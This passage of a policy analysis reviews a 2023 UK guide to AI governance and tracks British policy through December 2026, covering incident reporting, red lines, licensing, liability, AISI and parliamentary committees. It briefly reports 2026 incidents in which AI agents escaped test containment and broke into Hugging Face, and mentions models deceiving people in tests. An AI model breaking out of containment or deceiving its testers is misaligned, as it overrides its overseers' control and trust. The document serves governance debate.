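Under incident sharing, government would collect cases of accidental and malicious harm and look for patterns that no single company could see. Janjeva and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, as an example. They do not say what counts as an incident, who must report one or how soon. OpenAI's slow disclosures in 2026 suggest that these details matter. A reporting deadline would have helped with the incidents the company knew about, but not with those it had yet to discover.

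A red line is a use of AI that government rules out. Janjeva and colleagues want a red line for autonomous agents in critical infrastructure, and name the power supply and the nuclear deterrent as functions that humans should control. They also suggest barring AI systems from taking irreversible actions without a person's authorisation. Policy documents or codes of practice would set out these limits, so they would not necessarily be legally binding.

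By December 2026 the case for deciding early had become stronger, at least in the United States. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) report that AI is becoming essential to running the energy grid, transport and communications. They expect it to gradually replace human workers, leaving fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. As a warning, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues want to make AI in infrastructure safer rather than keep it out. The guide's red line would also allow a good deal of AI. It would permit a program that forecasts demand for electricity, but not an agent that shuts down power stations by itself. The hard cases are in between, such as a system whose recommendations an engineer has only seconds to approve.

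Licensing would let government decide who may develop certain models. The decision could depend on computing power, capability tests, the algorithm's design or the intended use. Because a licensing system could take years to set up, Janjeva and colleagues suggest starting with a register of who is training the most sophisticated language models and whether those models might break export controls or other laws. They compare it to the registration of companies and of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Registration would mainly give government information, whereas licensing would also let it refuse permission. Both need a threshold, and the falling costs that Bernardi and colleagues describe would make one based on a fixed amount of computing power harder to justify each year.

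Legal liability would make developers pay for harm their systems cause. Developers know most about their own systems, so the prospect of paying should encourage them to take more care. Someone harmed by an AI system can rarely show how it reached its output, which makes a claim hard to prove. Janjeva and colleagues cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which included a "presumption of causality" that would, in some circumstances, have a court assume the developer's fault had caused the harm unless the developer showed otherwise. Liability applies after the damage but can influence decisions made long before it, so it is more preventive than its place in the table suggests. It would do little about a harm too large for any company to pay for, or one that nobody could trace to a particular model.

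### One dangerous capability through all three stages

Suppose a company trains a model that turns out to be good at breaking into computer systems. Under the guide's proposals, the government would learn from the register that the company was training the model, and from the model report how it had performed in tests. Independent auditors would measure its hacking ability, and the company would have to protect it from theft. The company could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, limit who may use it, or decide not to release it. Testers would also need to keep the model away from real systems, a precaution that failed in several of the incidents of summer 2026.

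Completely removing a model's ability to find security weaknesses would also hurt defenders, who can use it to find flaws in their own systems. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage companies to give defenders access to their best models. If those models remain more capable than the ones available to everyone, defenders can repair flaws before attackers find them.

If the company released the model, it would first complete a safety checklist and then watch for misuse. Outside researchers could earn bounties for finding ways round its safeguards, and reports of attacks would go to a shared collection. The prospect of liability would give the company a reason to respond quickly. A red line would bar AI agents from controlling the power supply, which would limit the damage if somebody hijacked one.

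Over the following years, other developers would reproduce the ability more cheaply, some of them abroad and some without safeguards. The guide's longer-term policies would help officials notice this. Officials could track the progress of foreign models, and exemptions from competition law would let rival companies warn one another about flaws. By then, though, controls on the original developer would achieve little. Potential victims would depend more on the measures that Bernardi and colleagues propose, such as better detection of intruders, faster repairs, backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

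### The international proposals

A British register would not cover a model trained in California or Beijing. Janjeva and colleagues identify six challenges for global policy:

- The countries where people use AI often have no say in how companies elsewhere develop it.
- AI has so many uses that governments struggle to monitor it, and they collect and classify information differently.
- Countries that depend on foreign systems have little means of preventing harm except to stop using them.
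- Criminals and other non-state groups can misuse AI across borders.
- Governments will want exemptions for their own work, especially in national security.
- Countries may weaken their rules to attract investment, and companies can shop around for the weakest.

Janjeva and colleagues then set five criteria for a successful response. It should include a broad range of countries, give weight to those with less power, draw on many disciplines, reduce differences in what the parties know, and adapt as the technology changes. These criteria conflict with one another. Including more countries is likely to slow negotiations, and involving more disciplines may delay agreement. Companies would have to be more open about their most advanced models without revealing details that an adversary could use. They acknowledge the trade-offs but leave others to resolve them, saying they hope to start a conversation.

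One of the guide's suggestions is a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research on climate change for governments. An AI equivalent would report on the state of the technology and try to build agreement about its risks. The comparison is useful, but AI experts lack the agreement that climate scientists have, so an AI panel would have to do more to create the consensus it reported. It would also have to work much faster than the IPCC, whose full assessments take years.

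Janjeva and colleagues suggest that countries agree on minimum standards for safety and respect for human rights while differing on much else, such as how to use AI in schools. They think Britain could help broker such an agreement because it can set an AI strategy separate from those of the EU, the United States and China. Britain would try policies at home, evaluate them and promote the successful ones abroad. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), published a month before the guide by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London-based research institute, is more explicit that international efforts depend on domestic policy. It argues that international agreements are unlikely to make AI safer without strong national rules to influence what developers do.

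Enforcement is the least developed part of the plan. Janjeva and colleagues want international institutions with the expertise to monitor AI across borders and some ability to penalise governments. Their possible models are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, World Trade Organisation rules and bilateral trade agreements. They do not choose among these or explain why the countries leading in AI would accept penalties.

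## What became of the proposals by December 2026

By December 2026, British policy had moved in the guide's direction mainly where money and voluntary cooperation were enough. Britain had an internationally recognised institute for testing frontier models and was spending hundreds of millions of pounds on AI testing and cyber defence, but no law required AI companies to submit frontier models for testing or to report incidents involving them.

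That does not show that the guide changed policy. Many people were making similar proposals in 2023, and some of the government's plans came before the guide. Sunak had announced the expert taskforce and the companies' promise of early access to their models two months before the guide appeared. Two of the government's main statements on AI in late 2026, Narayan's September report to Parliament and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office, do not mention the guide.

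### The guide's readers and CLTR's later work

A month after the guide was published, the law firm CMS put a detailed summary online, CMS Law-Now's *A Roadmap to a Resilient AI Ecosystem* (2023). It covers all twelve risk pathways and all 25 levers, and notes which levers belong to the key recommendations. The summary is neutral, though it ends by citing both the guide's call for speed and a House of Commons committee's warning that unless Britain introduced AI legislation in November 2023, other laws, such as the EU's AI Act, might become the standard by default.

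BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, also recorded an audio version of the guide for a series of readings from its courses. It tells listeners that most of the findings apply outside Britain too. Neither the recording nor the law firm's summary is evidence that a minister or official acted on the guide.

In September 2025, CLTR published a report on how well prepared the UK was for security incidents involving AI, a subject that the guide's levers largely left out. Whittaker described the report for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. CLTR expected the risk of major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure, to keep growing as AI became more powerful and more widely used.

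A year later the government committed £115 million to two new programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to enable government to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The second is close to CLTR's subject, but Narayan linked it to that summer's incidents and did not credit CLTR.

### An institute without legal powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of commitments made at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and, according to Narayan, was the first body of its kind in the world. It expanded quickly, and its *Fourth progress report*, issued shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024, lists more than 30 technical researchers and Inspect, a testing platform that anyone can use. By then its staff had tested several publicly available models for hacking ability, knowledge of chemistry and biology, strength of safeguards and ability to act autonomously.

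Janjeva and colleagues had complained that governments lacked institutions able to follow technical progress over the long term and survive a change of government. AISI has done both so far. Andy Burnham, the Labour politician who became Prime Minister in the summer of 2026, told MPs that Sunak deserved credit for creating "a global asset". Burnham abolished the technology department, which had been responsible for AISI, and in September ministers admitted that parts of the department had not yet been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). Narayan became minister for AI, with a post in both the Cabinet Office and the business department and the right to attend Cabinet.

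AISI's remit is much narrower than the guide's map of risks. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a statement published by UK Parliament, the technology secretary said the institute concentrated on serious risks with security implications and did not decide what counted as bias or discrimination. Other government programmes dealt with those issues, whereas the guide had tried to keep both kinds of concern in one framework.

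AISI also depends on the cooperation of the companies it studies. It cannot require a developer to show it a model before release, disclose an incident or respond to a worrying test result. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules, says the government promised to make AISI a statutory body when it responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for benefiting from AI. In the autumn of 2026 AISI still had no statutory powers.

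The weakness became more obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan asking what rules required companies to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked how confident he was that developers were testing their models properly before release.

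### Two committees call for legislation

Two parliamentary committees concluded that autumn that Britain needed new law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported first, publishing *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September after an inquiry of more than a year. The report is largely about harms people already experience. Witnesses described sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner profiling systems that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that singles out workers for discipline without good reason.

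The committee found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot a danger. Existing laws also put responsibility on users instead of designers, because they apply mainly once a system is in use. The committee's finding is close to the guide's argument for acting where a risk begins, although the committee reached it by asking who can get redress.

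The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes an AI bill with duties at every stage of a system's life, enforced by a single independent body. Parliament would ban a few uses after a public consultation. Other high-risk systems would need approval in advance, and low-risk systems would face lighter rules.

Two months later came the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which is mostly about frontier models. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements:

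- no definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable;
- no legal power to obtain access to models;
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
- too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release;
- no requirement to produce evidence of safety before release;
- no mandatory incident reporting;
- no power to restrict or halt deployment;
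- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model for anyone to download;
- inadequate liability and redress;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

Several of these match the guide's levers closely, including access to information, incident reporting, independent checks and liability. Others reflect what people had learned since 2023. None of the 25 levers specifically covers protecting whistleblowers or containing a model during its developer's own tests, and containment was the problem in the incidents of 2026.

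The committee recommends combining targeted regulation with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It does not expect one law to close all the gaps. Like the guide, it argues that Britain needs public trust to get the full benefit of AI. It says the incidents have damaged that trust.

### Why ministers want an international agreement first

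Burnham did not dispute the danger. On 30 November he read MPs parts of a letter AISI had sent him the day before. AISI had written that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" about what would follow, but believed AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

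Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He proposed four principles: humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. According to the Prime Minister's Office, AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

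Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that these principles echoed the committee's report, according to the transcript Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The committee had reported only twelve days earlier, so it may have had some influence, but Burnham attributed his intervention to AISI and to conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The influence of a think-tank paper published three years earlier is even harder to trace.

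UK ministers are reluctant to legislate. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of frontier models. He argued that the US and China dominate frontier development and that a country regulating alone could lose access to the technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) also reports his concern that a British law could cost the country access to the newest models.

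This argument has some merit, because Britain is a smaller market than the EU or the United States, and a company could release a model there late or not at all without losing much. The business committee itself accepts that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction.

But a government can sometimes get information from a foreign company. OpenAI notified the EU authorities after the Hugging Face incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. What a government can require depends on the details of its laws. EU rules did not require an independent investigation, and California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

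Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the Prime Minister's principles, because a government would need legal powers to make an unwilling company admit independent experts, with or without an international agreement. Ministers have also mostly reversed the guide's plan to test policies at home before promoting them abroad. The exception is AISI, which Britain built at home first and whose expertise Burnham is now offering to other countries.

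The government has not permanently ruled out legislation. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Some critics have had the opposite worry, that ministers focused too much on a narrow idea of AI safety. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took this view in its February 2024 report on large language models, according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The committee wanted ministers to do more to promote the opportunities of AI while dealing with near-term security and social risks. Otherwise, it warned, Britain would fall behind its competitors, lose influence and come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. It also feared that a few large firms would capture the regulators and dominate the market.

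Much of this is compatible with the guide, which also warned about industry's influence and treated bias and concentrated power as separate pathways. The House of Lords report (2024) also has sections on liability, high-risk testing and auditing standards. The disagreement is about priorities. The incidents of 2026 have made it harder to treat loss of control as a distant concern, but the human rights committee's evidence suggests that the Lords were right about social risks, for which there is still no equivalent of AISI.

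Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October, that specialists still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. In 2023, Janjeva and colleagues blamed that kind of disagreement for slow policy. Since then the government has built an institute, renamed it and reorganised the departments around it without waiting for experts to agree, so disagreement was probably less of an obstacle than Janjeva and colleagues thought.

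### The nine recommendations

The table compares policy in December 2026 with what each recommendation sought. It does not imply that the guide caused the changes.

| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Model reporting and information sharing | AISI studies models that companies choose to share. It has no legal right of access. | Partial and voluntary |
| Systematic incident analysis | The government is paying for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Developers have no general duty to report incidents. | Limited |
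| Measuring jobs, innovation and public attitudes | AISI publishes evidence on how fast AI is advancing, and the government assessed the effect on jobs in January 2026. | Substantial on innovation, partial on jobs |
| Privacy-preserving training | The subject is not among the business committee's ten gaps or Burnham's four principles. | Unclear |
| Assessments before deployment and monitoring after it | AISI works with developers before release. Ministers oppose compulsory testing. | Partial and voluntary |
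| Watermarking and detection of AI-generated content | This is also missing from the ten gaps and the four principles. | Unclear |
| AI assurance | The government supports work on assurance, but companies need not have their safety claims independently verified. | Partial |
| Red lines in critical infrastructure | Ministers are considering stronger cybersecurity protections for autonomous systems. | Limited |
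| Licensing, registration and liability | Both committees want binding rules for developers. Ministers have not proposed them. | Little |

Britain has gone furthest in measuring AI's progress. AISI reported in May 2026 that, in tests, the length of hacking task a frontier model could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend. The institute also publishes a broader report on frontier AI. In the announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, called the first edition the most robust public evidence on the subject yet from a government body.

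One of the guide's international ideas also made some progress. AISI published the first version of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI in 2024, and Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, sent the final version to Onwurah's committee the following January. The report gives governments a shared account of the evidence, as the climate panel's assessments do, but Janjeva and colleagues had in mind a standing international body.

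The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to a law on reporting AI incidents. It would require serious cyberattacks to be reported within 24 hours, and covers essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The government would then learn quickly of an attack on a hospital, whether or not AI was involved. But a developer that caught its own model deceiving people in a test would not have to report it, because the requirement applies to cyberattacks. The guide proposed that government collect both kinds of case.

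The bill is part of a larger effort to protect potential victims, the area where ministers have been most willing to act. The latest Budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Another £210 million supports the security of public services under an existing plan. These defences go well beyond the guide's levers. They also avoid Reynolds's objection to a domestic law, because they would still be useful if a dangerous model came from abroad.

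The table shows only that privacy-preserving training and watermarking were not prominent in the main debate of late 2026. Companies can adopt both without a national policy, and regulators can encourage them. The human rights committee said that AI seriously threatens privacy, but it emphasised legal remedies, such as stronger protection against the misuse of automated decisions. It also wants people to know when AI is being used in ways that significantly affect them, such as when software helps decide a benefit claim, but this would not help voters recognise fake photographs.

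Assurance has attracted support partly because it could make money. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a world leader in exporting it, which would also give the country more say in how AI develops. For now, developers can decide whether to let outsiders check their claims. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. That would be a stronger check than a certificate, provided the companies could not choose which findings to publish.

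Burnham's principle that humans must always remain in control is broader than the guide's red line, but it does not specify any system that an agent may not run. In September Narayan promised to consider whether official cybersecurity rules and guidance should do more about increasingly autonomous AI. The National Cyber Security Centre had already published advice on deploying agents securely. Such rules would make an agent in a power station safer, but Janjeva and colleagues wanted to bar agents from some jobs altogether.

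Keeping a person in charge may also be harder than it sounds. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warns that having a human in an automated process does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. The committee was writing about decisions that affect individuals, but the point applies equally to an engineer who approves whatever an agent recommends, so a red line that required only a human signature would achieve little.

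Licensing, registration and liability have advanced least. The human rights committee's proposal for prior approval somewhat resembles licensing, but it would apply to particular high-risk systems rather than determine who may develop AI. Registration would be cheaper, and because it need not delay any release, it would be less likely to provoke the companies Reynolds worries about losing. The guide suggested registration as a first step, but more than three years later ministers had proposed neither registration nor licensing.
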